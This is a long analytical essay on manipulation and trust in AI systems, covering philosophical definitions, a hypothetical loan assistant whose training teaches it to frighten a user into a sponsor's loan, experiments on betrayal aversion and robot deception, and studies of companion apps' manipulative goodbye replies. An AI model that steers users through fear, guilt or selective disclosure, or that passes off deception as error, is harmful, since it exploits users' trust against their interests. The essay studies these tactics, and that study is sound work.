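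The post seems to account for this, because it identifies the algorithm as the manipulator but makes companies responsible for precautions. If an algorithm can manipulate by itself, we can ask whether the company took enough care before releasing it, whatever its engineers intended. Otherwise, a company could defend itself by showing that its engineers hadn't intended to manipulate anyone.

### Carelessness

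Klenk thinks that manipulation does require an aim, but a less demanding one than an intention to lead someone astray. On Klenk's definition, a person manipulates someone if:

1. he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method; and
2. he disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she has for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator thinks, though not necessarily consciously, roughly this: "I want you to do this, and I would use this method whether or not it showed you your reasons for doing it." He may still care a great deal about his target's reasons, because the second part of that thought is about his choice of method. Parents who get a small child to wear a coat by making it a race know that she has a good reason to wear it, but showing her that reason is not why they choose the race.

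Klenk's software example is Headspace, a meditation app that reminds users to be mindful. He suggests asking whether the designers would have used the reminders even if the reminders had not shown users any reason to be mindful. The reminders are manipulative if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people opening the app, but not if the designers chose them to help users see why a break would do them good. The same reminder could therefore be manipulative in one app and not in another.

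The developers in variant 4 seem to meet both of Klenk's conditions. They aimed to get users to accept offers, and they rewarded whatever achieved this, without asking whether it would help users see which loan suited them. Their method was in effect to do whatever worked, which shows almost no care for people's reasons, though they might object that they never chose to frighten people because they didn't know it was happening. On Klenk's account, then, the developers manipulated Ana, and we can say so without supposing that the machine schemed. But they didn't do it deliberately in the sense that requires an intention to frighten her or otherwise lead her into a fault.

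This verdict is less damning than it sounds, because Klenk's definition is broad. He accepts that it makes a great many commercial dealings manipulative, since few sellers choose their methods to show buyers what reasons they have, and he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. A critic of the developers would also need to argue that they owed Ana some care about her reasons. They probably did if the company had offered her advice, but that duty would come from the offer, not from Klenk's definition.

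Klenk also asks whether the machine itself could be a manipulator. In 2021 he argued that most AI systems couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons, and so might be able to influence people only by manipulating them. That argument is harder to make about a chatbot that can list the reasons for and against a loan. Yet a chatbot might list them only because lists of reasons got people to accept offers in training, so the ability to state reasons isn't enough to show that its influence isn't manipulative. A more basic difficulty with calling the machine a manipulator is that the first condition requires an aim. If the assistant has no aims, it can't be careless about Ana's reasons.

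*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) changes the question from what it takes to manipulate to what it takes to be manipulated. Klenk asks us to imagine that Iago is a cyborg. Whatever is wrong with Othello's belief about Desdemona would still be wrong, so we can tell that Othello has been manipulated without knowing what goes on inside Iago. Klenk proposes that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. If Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, the result would have been tragic, but nobody would call it manipulation. If she had been unfaithful, his belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how he came by it.

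On this account, Ana can say she was manipulated without identifying a manipulator. But she does have to identify an injustice, and the account depends heavily on the phrase "in the right way". If a thief steals her savings and she takes out a loan to pay the rent, an injustice explains why she borrowed, but the thief hasn't manipulated her into borrowing. In variant 4, the most obvious injustice is that a company offered her advice but gave her something designed to get her to say yes. So even an account that starts with the victim seems to depend on what the company owed her.

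### What would count as intent in a machine?

Carroll and colleagues discuss four markers that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They describe how researchers might try to measure each one, but don't settle on a single definition.

They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect some objective. This definition is meant to distinguish a system that frightens a user by chance from one that does so systematically to get a result. They stress that it isn't a claim about whether machines have minds, and that it doesn't relieve designers of responsibility. They cite Hal Ashton, who has adapted ideas from criminal law. Under his basic definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will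 cause the result, and benefits from it.

Ana's assistant could have listed the lenders in order of cost. It can observe whether she accepts, and its training rewarded acceptance, so it benefits in the limited sense that software can. Foresight is harder to establish. The assistant may represent internally that a frightened user is more likely to sign, or it may have learned to mention the rent without representing why this works. Developers can't simply look this up, because a language model doesn't store what it has learned about the world in a form they can easily read.

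Another approach is to change the circumstances and see what the system does. Carroll and colleagues cite work by Zachary Kenton and others that defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose the developers set up a test in which anxious users become less likely to borrow. If the assistant switches to soothing them, it looks as though it was frightening people to get them to borrow. If it keeps mentioning the rent, it may just have a habit. But the assistant might switch only after further training, which would show that the training process is sensitive to what works, not that the assistant plans anything when it talks to Ana.

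Manipulation can be open, as a teenager's nagging is. The reason for defining it as covert is to distinguish it from persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she doesn't. But in Klenk's example, Zaire, who works in online marketing, knows exactly why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches, and they still make her doubt her decision not to have children. She hasn't agreed to this influence, yet it would be strange to call it coercion.

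Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the target noticed it. Governments might then conclude that they should teach the public to be more alert and leave the manipulators alone.

In variant 4, unusually, neither Ana nor the developers know that the assistant has learned to frighten her. Asking users whether they noticed anything would help little, partly because the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

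Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Ana might have found a cheaper loan, borrowed from her sister or missed the rent, and whether the assistant harmed her may depend on which of these we compare with. People change anyway, often for the better, so we can't treat every change in a user as harmful. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises and is supposed to change what its students believe.

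No single marker is enough to establish who acted deliberately. Incentives are probably the most useful marker for a developer who wants to prevent manipulation, because she can examine and change what she rewards before anyone uses the system. If she rewarded the assistant for finding loans that users could afford and were still content with a year later, frightening them would bring it less reward. It might still bring some, since the assistant could also influence how content users are.

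### Influence on a whole population

Benn and Lazar would probably think that this discussion focuses too much on Ana. They argue that most automated influence is unlikely to change any particular person's behaviour, and that it matters because of its effect on large groups. They call this "stochastic manipulation". An advertisement that sways one voter in two hundred has little effect on the average voter, but it may decide a close election.

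Benn and Lazar also argue that a manipulator wrongs someone less seriously if his attempt was unlikely to work. Imagine that one person manipulates a victim with a method that is almost certain to succeed, while another tries a feeble method on twenty-five people and succeeds with one. If the second person's success were as serious a wrong as the first's, his failures would have to be nearly as serious too, since a failed attempt isn't much better than a success when only luck separates them. But the twenty-four people he failed to influence plainly have much weaker complaints than the first person's victim. Benn and Lazar conclude that the one he did influence also has a weaker complaint, because using a method that will probably fail shows less disrespect than using one that is almost certain to work.

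The argument may be right about a man trying his luck, but it is less convincing about a company with a million users. If the company is practically certain that frightening them will lead about five thousand to sign, it isn't taking a chance. Each of the five thousand might reasonably object to being part of the expected total. Benn and Lazar were also writing about advertisements and feeds, and they note that people are harder to sway when more is at stake. An assistant that has access to Ana's rent, her debts and the date of her next payday may be considerably better at persuading her than an advertisement.

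Benn and Lazar's main concern is power. A few companies can influence very large numbers of people, and the rest of us can't find out how well that influence works. Even ineffective influence does damage if people believe it works, because citizens who think others have been manipulated stop taking their opinions seriously. Individual consent doesn't make such power legitimate. Benn and Lazar see no easy solution, because the obvious remedy, a central authority that could hold the companies to common standards, would itself need a great deal of power.

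On this view, "Who deliberately manipulated Ana?" may be the wrong question. If every lender's app rewards acceptances because its competitors' apps do, sacking one reckless developer won't change much. This is a good reason to want rules for the whole industry, but Ana still has a complaint against the company whose advice she took, and that company can't answer it by pointing out that the market is badly organised.

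### When the makers find out

Suppose that six months after the launch, an analyst at the company studies the conversations and finds that users whose rent is almost due get warnings about eviction and accept the sponsor's loan far more often than other users. She reports this to her managers. They could retrain the assistant but decide not to, because they would lose some of the sponsor's money.

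From then on, their case seems no different from variant 3, in which the company gave the instruction. Suppose a shopkeeper discovers that his till has been adding a pound to every bill. The overcharging was a fault in the till until he found out, but if he now decides to leave the till as it is, he is cheating his customers, even though he never touched the settings.

The managers now intend to influence users by means of exaggerated fear, though they might say that they only foresee the fear. They want the extra acceptances, and they know that the fear produces them. If the warnings stopped frightening people, the managers would have no reason to keep them. A dentist, by contrast, foresees that a filling will hurt but doesn't intend the pain, because it contributes nothing to the filling. The managers' intention is enough for deliberate manipulation on the strictest of these accounts, even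 if they wish their customers well.

Perhaps more often, nobody will know that much. A company may test two versions of an assistant, find that one sells more loans, and release it without asking why. The company has then chosen steering because it gets results, without knowing that the assistant steers anyone. This looks like carelessness in Klenk's sense. It is worse if someone suggests reading the conversations and the managers decline, because people who avoid checking usually suspect what they would find.

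Judging by OpenAI's own account, its handling of GPT-4o was careless rather than deliberate, because it withdrew the update soon after it understood the effect. If it had understood the effect and kept the update because people liked it, the same flattery would have become deliberate manipulation, even with no change to the code.

### "The objective, or the effect"

Intention is hard to prove, so lawmakers have a practical reason not to make everything depend on it. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who notes that most American state and federal law on deceptive trade practices doesn't require intention. She expects systems designed to maximise profit to manipulate consumers, and thinks enforcement will be very difficult unless the law and its standards of evidence change.

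The European Union's AI Act combines tests of purpose and effect. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the system has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The system must also lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

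The words "or the effect" seem to cover variant 4, since the company can't escape by showing that distortion was never its objective. The recitals, which explain the Act's provisions, add that the company need not have intended to cause significant harm. But the word "purposefully" may exclude it, because that word describes the techniques, and the developers could argue that they never meant to use manipulative ones. A regulator might reply that the technique serves a purpose within the system, which is close to the view in the Cardiff post, or that the company acquired the purpose when it found out and did nothing. The second reply is easier to defend, but it wouldn't help anyone who signed before the analyst reported.

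The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases that matter for trust. If the sponsor's loan costs Ana £20 more than the best alternative, the company may have breached her trust without doing anything that Article 5 prohibits. The requirement is reasonable for a law that bans products outright, but because of it, complying with the Act doesn't show that a company has honoured its users' trust.

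### Duties of loyalty

The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating online companies that collect people's data as "information fiduciaries", an idea close to Schneier's. He thinks people depend on these companies much as patients depend on doctors, because the companies know a great deal about them, invite their trust and are hard to check. The companies would owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though less extensive ones than a doctor's. In 2018 Senator Brian Schatz introduced a similar bill, the Data Care Act, in the US Congress.

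A duty of loyalty would deal with variant 4 more directly than a ban on manipulation would. A court wouldn't have to decide whether the assistant had intentions or what the developers expected it to learn. It could ask whether a company that owed Ana loyalty had trained her adviser to get loans accepted whether or not they suited her. The company chose that training knowingly, even if it didn't know what the training would produce.

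Lina Khan and David Pozen object to Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that the directors of these companies already owe fiduciary duties to the companies and their shareholders, which may conflict with loyalty to users. A doctor can make a living by treating patients well, but a company funded by targeted advertising profits from keeping people on its site and learning about them. Such a company might have to give up its business model to meet a strict duty of loyalty, and a weaker duty would do little more than improve its image. Khan and Pozen also worry that the proposal would distract from remedies that limit the companies' power, such as competition law.

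Balkin has replied that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority over shareholders' wishes. This answers the point about conflicting duties fairly well, but the point about incentives less so, since a company would still gain from every undetected act of disloyalty, and learned manipulation is hard to detect.

The objection is stronger for some companies than for others. Ana's budgeting company could charge a monthly fee, stop taking money from lenders and reward its assistant for loans that users repay. It would then have little reason to be disloyal. If it keeps earning its income from the sponsor, a duty of loyalty would require it to act against its own interests whenever someone asked about a loan.

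## How do people react when a machine breaks their trust?

A court could find that the budgeting company had been disloyal to Ana without asking how she felt. But her feelings affect whether she complains, leaves or takes the assistant's advice next time. Economists and psychologists have studied such reactions in experiments, at first with people as the trustees.

### Betrayal aversion between people

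Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, asked whether trusting a stranger is just a gamble on what the stranger will do. In their game, the first player can choose a sure $10 for each player or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player then either splits the gains, so that each gets $15, or takes $22 and leaves the first player $8.

A first player who cares only about his average winnings should trust if the chance of a fair split is at least (10 − 8)/(15 − 8), or about 0.29. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked first players to name the lowest chance they would accept. If the share of fair second players in the session was at least that minimum, the second player's choice counted. Otherwise, the first player got his $10. His answer couldn't change the share, so he had no reason to misstate his minimum.

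Other participants faced the same payoffs, but a marble drawn from a bowl decided the outcome. In one version, a second person who had no say was also paid.

| What decides the outcome | People deciding | Average lowest acceptable chance | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| A marble, with a second person paid | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| A marble, with nobody else paid | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

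People wanted much better odds from a person than from a bowl of marbles. Only 9 of the 31 second players chose the fair split, so at least half of the first players had asked for better odds than that and took the $10. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that losing $2 because someone chose to take it hurts people beyond the loss of the money. They call the reluctance to risk this extra hurt betrayal aversion.

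They admit that other explanations fit their data. People may dislike giving up control, having to judge a stranger's character, or owing their winnings to someone's kindness. But in other experiments, employers have paid to punish workers who accepted a generous wage and then shirked, which a dislike of losing control wouldn't explain. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, in *Betrayal Aversion*, later found the same general pattern in six countries, including Brazil and Oman.

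*What you don't know won't hurt you*, by Jason Aimone and Daniel Houser, raises a different problem: loss aversion could explain part of the gap. Someone who expects most strangers to be fair, for instance, might see any lower chance of fair treatment as a loss and hold out for a better one. Aimone and Houser therefore kept the chance of betrayal fixed and varied whether people could find out that their own partner had betrayed them. People trusted substantially less when they could find out.

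Many people would rather not know that someone has betrayed them. Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, report that when an earlier experiment gave investors a way to avoid learning of a personal betrayal, 46.2% took it. They also describe an experiment in which shielding investors from this knowledge led trustees to betray them more often, perhaps because the trustees knew they would no longer be hurting anyone's feelings, and trust collapsed.

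If people dread finding out about a betrayal rather than the betrayal itself, betrayal aversion is poor protection against covert manipulation. Ana would hate to learn that her assistant had steered her to the sponsor's loan, but the company has arranged things so that she won't find out. If trustees behave better when they expect the other person to find out, concealment also removes that restraint.

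Aimone and colleagues also measured betrayal aversion in individuals by asking each of 56 students for the lowest chance they would accept from a person and from a random draw. About 45% demanded better odds from the person, 23% treated the two alike, and 32% demanded better odds from the draw. The average gap was only 4 percentage points, compared with 22 in the table above. The students may have narrowed the gap by trying to look consistent, but the study's design also removed some rival explanations, so the original gap probably overstates the effect. Almost a third of the students demanded better odds from the draw, so predicting how any particular user will react is risky.

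### Safety products that cause harm

In 2003, a year before that first trust game appeared, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published experiments on things that cause the harm they are supposed to prevent. The trustee in these experiments was often a product. In one task, which Aimone and colleagues describe, people chose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. With the first airbag, the risk of dying in a serious accident was 2%. With the second, it was 1%, plus a 0.01% risk that the airbag would come out with enough force to kill someone who would otherwise have survived.

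The second car is safer, since 1.01% is about half of 2%. Yet most people preferred the riskier option in choices like this one, including those about smoke alarms and vaccines. When Koehler and Gershoff replaced the extra risk with an equal one that the safety device didn't cause, most people chose the safer product. So trouble understanding small numbers can't fully explain their preference.

Participants also reacted more strongly to a crime when the criminal had a duty to guard against it. They saw more betrayal in treason by a military officer than by an orchestra conductor. An airbag has no duties, but it is meant to protect people, and that seems to be enough to produce a similar reaction. A company that sells its assistant as a guard against bad loans may face more anger over a bad loan than a company that sells a calculator.

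The reaction is partly emotional. *Safety First?* (Gershoff and Koehler, 2011) reports five studies in which people chose the safer product more often when something dampened their feelings about the betrayal, such as when they were choosing for someone else or when the product failed to act instead of actively doing harm.

Cass Sunstein regards betrayal aversion as a moral rule of thumb that can misfire. Koehler and Gershoff (2005) disagree in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*. They have a point about betrayal between people, because a reputation for resenting betrayal may discourage it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an airbag. A buyer can still discourage the airbag's manufacturer, but doing so by picking the car with the 2% risk means accepting greater danger.

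### Machines that seem to be agents

A chatbot seems more like an agent than an airbag does, meaning it seems more like something that thinks, plans and acts. Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* that this perception affects trust in three ways. When an AI system seems more like an agent, it also seems more capable, which increases trust. Users care more about whether the system itself seems trustworthy, including whether it seems benevolent, and less about whether its designer does. Because of betrayal aversion, they also expect to be hurt more if the system fails them.

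Making a system more humanlike could raise trust through the first effect or lower it through the third. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* compares the second effect to a puppet show: "The more animated the puppet, the less noticeable its strings are." This gives some support to Ryan's worry that talk of trustworthy AI helps companies avoid responsibility. If Ana considers only whether the assistant seems kind, she overlooks the question of who pays the company.

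Several experiments relevant to the third effect compare machines with people. Kormylo's doctoral dissertation, *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023), describes a simulated financial market in which participants could hand their investment decisions to either a human or an algorithmic adviser, with the same risk of betrayal from each. Betrayal aversion reduced use of the human adviser by 16% but had no effect on use of the algorithm. The journal version, *Till Tech Do Us Part* (2025), adds that participants' reluctance to take the human's advice cut their later earnings by 20%.

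The wariness cost participants money because the two advisers were equally risky. If companies secretly steered their algorithms towards sponsors, people would instead lose money by not being wary of them. People who don't fear betrayal by an algorithm may also be slower to suspect that someone is using it to betray them.

Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, used a trust game in which the trustee was either a person or a machine that made each choice as often as people did. Participants trusted the person less than the machine, even after the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about how others would behave and their attitude to unknown odds. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger in participants paired with a person. It measured their expressions while they were deciding, so they were angry at the prospect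 of betrayal, not at an actual one.

Not every study finds that people trust other people less than machines. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018), in *Trust in Humans and Robots*, gave each investor $10 to divide between himself and a trustee, whose share they tripled. The trustee was a person, a robot, or a robot whose winnings went to a person, and both robots copied what people had done in earlier games. Investors sent similar amounts in all three cases. Their social emotions differed, which the researchers take to include anger, gratitude, guilt and pride, but their frustration and contentment, which people also feel about things like the weather, did not. This resembles Baier's distinction between being let down and being merely disappointed, since an investor can be frustrated with a robot that keeps his $10 but will find it harder to be angry with it on his own account.

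These machines copied human choices, so participants had no reason to expect worse treatment from them. People may expect worse from a commercial chatbot. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports a study in which people played five games, sometimes knowing that ChatGPT was making the other player's decisions. They cooperated less when they knew this, because they expected ChatGPT to be selfish and unfair. That expectation is different from an extra dislike of being betrayed by a machine.

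None of these experiments tests Vanneste and Puranam's argument directly, because a person differs from a machine in many ways besides seeming to be an agent. A better test would make the same machine seem more or less like an agent. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) comes closer. The researchers varied how humanlike an AI system was, then gave participants 100 points and let them send some to it. The system received three times what they sent and decided how much to return. The researchers told participants that it wanted to maximise its own points. The humanlike design made people see the system as more humanlike, but its effect on trust differed around the world.

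This result is compatible with Vanneste and Puranam's view, but most other results would have been too. A theory that allows trust to rise or fall needs to predict which will happen and where. Vanneste and Puranam do offer propositions about the setting and about how trust changes with experience, and testing these would be more informative than testing whether trust rises or falls overall.

### Mistakes and broken promises

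Psychologists call it a competence violation when an adviser fails someone through lack of skill, and an integrity violation when the cause is a lack of honesty or goodwill. A mistake by Ana's assistant in calculating her repayments is a competence violation, whereas the company commits an integrity violation when it has the assistant steer her.

People tend to draw different conclusions from a mistake than from a lie. Good accountants sometimes make mistakes, so one mistake doesn't prove much about an accountant's skill. But dishonest people behave honestly whenever it suits them, so one proven lie is strong evidence about someone's character. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues asked people to assess a job applicant, an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the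 accusation was incompetence, but a denial worked better when it was dishonesty, presumably because an apology would have confirmed that the applicant was dishonest.

Sarah Sebo, Priyanka Krishnamurthi and Brian Scassellati made a similar comparison with a robot in *"I Don't Believe You"* (2019). Eighty-two people each played a competitive game against a robot that broke a promise to them. The researchers varied whether the broken promise appeared to be a failure of competence or of integrity, and whether the robot then apologised or denied the violation. Participants were significantly more likely to retaliate when the robot seemed dishonest and denied the violation.

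Denial helped the dishonest accountant but not the robot. This may have more to do with evidence than with a difference between people and robots. The people assessing the accountant had only heard an accusation, while the robot's opponents had just watched it break its word, so they knew its denial was a second lie.

*Do Humans Trust Robots that Violate Moral Trust?* (2024), by Zahra Rezaei Khavas and colleagues, compares the two kinds of failure more directly. A hundred people worked with a robot on an online search task. In some cases the robot performed poorly, and in others it failed morally, for example by breaking a commitment. The researchers matched the size and consequences of the failures, and trust fell further after the moral ones. So participants were not responding only to what they had lost, though one online task with a hundred people is a fairly narrow basis for a general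 claim.

In both experiments, the participants could tell which sort of failure they were looking at, which is often hard to do. In *Lying About Lying* (2023), Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard gave 341 people an online simulation of a drive to hospital with a dying friend. A robotic assistant warned them that it had detected police ahead and advised them to keep to the speed limit. On arrival they learned that there had been no police. Many such false warnings would be sensor errors, and the researchers found that people recognised the deception only after being told explicitly that the robot had deceived them.

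Similarly, if Ana discovers that the sponsor's loan was expensive, she will probably think the assistant made a mistake. A manipulator who is caught can therefore often pass off an integrity violation as a competence violation, as Baier's plumber does when he pretends to have been doing his best. Users may even assume incompetence without any such pretence, if they believe that software can make mistakes but can't manipulate people.

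The problem has grown as assistants have become more articulate. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) still lists separating reliability failures from strategic deception among the field's open problems. The deception it discusses includes selective disclosure, which is much harder to recognize than a broken promise in a game. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described above don't settle how people react to this subtler kind of deception, because they vary who or what the trustee is, not whether it failed through error or dishonesty.

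### What a machine's apology achieves

In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow studied how trust recovers between people. Participants played several rounds of a trust game with a partner who at first took advantage of them and later returned money consistently. Trust recovered when the partner had behaved badly without lying, but it never fully recovered when the partner had behaved just as badly and also deceived them, even after a promise, an apology and a run of fair behaviour. A promise to change sped up the recovery, but less so after deception.

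The money lost was the same with and without the lie. One explanation is that people use what someone says to interpret what he does. If your partner has lied to you, his later fairness or apology may be part of a plan to set you up, so his good behaviour is weaker evidence that you can trust him than it was before the lie.

When a person apologises, he usually admits that he did wrong, shows some regret and implies that he will act differently. A chatbot can produce the words of an apology without doing any of this. Its apology is evidence of how it will behave in future only if someone has changed the system, and the chatbot may not know whether anyone has.

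People still respond to such apologies. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song had participants take investment advice from an agent whose advice turned out badly. A humanlike agent regained more trust by blaming itself, and a machinelike agent by blaming outside causes. This fits Vanneste and Puranam's idea that people hold a system responsible to the extent that they see it as an agent. It also means that a designer can choose an agent's appearance and its apology together to regain the most trust, even if the apology is untrue.

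Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises from a robot co-worker in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023). After the robot had failed repeatedly, none of the four fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials were consistently the worst. The robot's failures were mistakes at work, so the results may not carry over to a machine that has cheated someone.

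The hospital drive does involve deception, and its result is the most troubling. After the false warning about the police, the assistant gave one of several responses. It might admit lying and apologise, add emotion to that apology, explain that it had lied to stop the driver from speeding while distressed, or just say "I'm sorry" without mentioning a lie. None of these restored trust completely, but the bare "I'm sorry" did best. Among people who knew that the assistant had lied, the explanation worked best.

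The apology probably worked because people who heard only "I'm sorry" still wrongly believed that the machine had made an honest mistake. By Noggle's standard, a company that chose the apology for that reason would be manipulating its users again, this time about whether it had manipulated them. Anyone judging a repair should therefore ask whether the trust is now deserved, which a higher questionnaire score doesn't show.

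Suppose Ana's company ends its deal with the sponsor, tells the affected users what the assistant was doing, and offers to cover the extra cost of their loans. The users may well trust the company less than if it had said nothing. But they would have some reason to believe that the assistant's advice had improved, and any who left would know the facts when they decided. An explanation has this advantage over an apology, provided it is true and somebody can check it.

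### Whether there was any trust to break

The second player in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game hasn't promised anything. He may never meet the first player, the instructions call his two choices "option 1" and "option 2", and the rules allow him to take the $22. On Hawley's account he has no commitment to break, though some people would say that he accepted a responsibility by agreeing to play. Economists use "betrayal" here mainly to mean that someone didn't return a favour. First players may dislike that intensely even if it isn't a breach of trust.

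Longer games don't necessarily show whether people trust a partner or have only learned to predict it. *AI与人谁更可信?* ("Who Is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?") describes a study in which 148 participants played twenty rounds with each of six partners. The partners were labelled human or AI, but a program decided their moves, and each returned money with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. After twenty rounds, a participant might predict very well how often a partner would return money without trusting that partner.

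A promise makes more difference than the number of rounds. When Sebo's robot broke a promise, its opponents had a specific complaint. It is unclear whether that complaint was against the robot or the researchers who wrote its lines, since the researchers had invited them to rely on the promise and planned all along to break it. But participants in such studies agree to take part in research, and the researchers normally explain the deception afterwards, so this is very different from being cheated by a bank.

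Trust is also hard to measure. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, notes that researchers rarely observe trust directly. They infer it from whether people take advice, share data or delegate decisions. It is uncertain how far laboratory and online results apply elsewhere. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that researchers have no agreed definition of appropriate trust and often confuse trust with reliance. A fall in "trust" after a violation may therefore mean that people felt wronged in one study, and only that they stopped following advice in another.

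Kirton distinguishes feeling betrayed from being betrayed, so even a perfect measure of the feeling would not settle the moral question of whether someone was betrayed. For instance, the participants who showed no aversion to betrayal by an algorithm could still have been cheated by someone using one.

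## What has been documented in deployed systems?

People in laboratory games usually know they are taking part in research, and they have only a few dollars to lose. Outside the laboratory, companies and academics have influenced people through everyday technology, and some of these cases are well documented. The same four questions apply to each case. Did people trust someone who owed them something because of that trust? Was the influence manipulative? Who, if anyone, intended it? Did its success depend on people's trust?

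### Facebook's experiment on its users' moods

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the lists of friends' posts that appear when users log in. It withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The largest change was about one word in a thousand.

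Every post users saw was genuine. But Mirsky and colleagues, discussing AI agents, point out that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even if every disclosed fact is true. A user whose feed left out her friends' good news got a gloomier picture of their lives than the facts supported. The researchers meant no harm, but they wanted to see whether this would affect her mood, so the influence was deliberate, and on most accounts it was also manipulative.

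It is harder to say what Facebook owed her. She used the feed to keep up with friends, as Facebook invited her to, and may have known that it couldn't show her everything. The paper treated her acceptance of the company's Data Use Policy as informed consent. But agreeing to let a company use your data is very different from agreeing to let it try to make you sadder. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether the study had met the usual standards of consent. Kramer apologised for how the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. He explained that the team had worried friends' negative posts might be driving people away from Facebook.

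The manipulation probably worked partly through trust, because people assumed the feed was a fair sample of their friends' news and didn't ask who was choosing it. But gloomy posts can lower the mood even of someone who doesn't trust the feed. The case is unusual because outsiders learned of it only when the researchers published it themselves.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI let people talk to an AI character as they would to a friend or partner. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these characters write when someone says goodbye. Many apps earn more the longer people stay, and a goodbye signals that someone is about to leave. In records from three chatbots, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and were more likely to do so in longer ones.

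The researchers then tested six apps, using a language model, GPT-4o, to play the user. After four exchanges they sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the companion's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. The paper's abstract calls these exchanges "real farewells", but the users were simulated. Two of the researchers read the replies, identified six manipulative tactics and sorted the replies by tactic, counting only those on which they agreed.

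In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one of the tactics. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. No reply from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, used any of them.

Two of the experiments tested five of these tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built, and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or a manipulative message taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In the other experiment, 1,137 people read a short farewell exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

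| Tactic | Part of the message | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed after the reply | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggesting it is too soon to go | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claiming to be neglected | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
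| Pressing for a response | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hinting at something to miss | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers tested four possible explanations for why participants stayed. Curiosity explained why they stayed after the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that he or she was leaving. Some were annoyed ("Are you threatening me?"), but far more were polite. One participant answered Jessie's emotional pleas with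 "You have been more than enough".

The hint kept people longest. Readers rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye but were no more likely to say they would leave the app, so it apparently did the company no harm. A company may therefore get no warning from angry customers that a tactic is too manipulative, and customers can't assume that the tactic will hurt its business.

However, manipulation may not account for all of those 98 seconds, because "I want to say one more thing" invites a reply and "Goodbye and take care" does not. A companion that had just remembered the name of a film the user was looking for might also keep her for another minute, and nobody would object. To isolate the effect of manipulation, a study would need to compare the hint with an honest reason to stay. By Noggle's standard, the hint is manipulative only if it is meant to make her more curious than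 the "one more thing" deserves.

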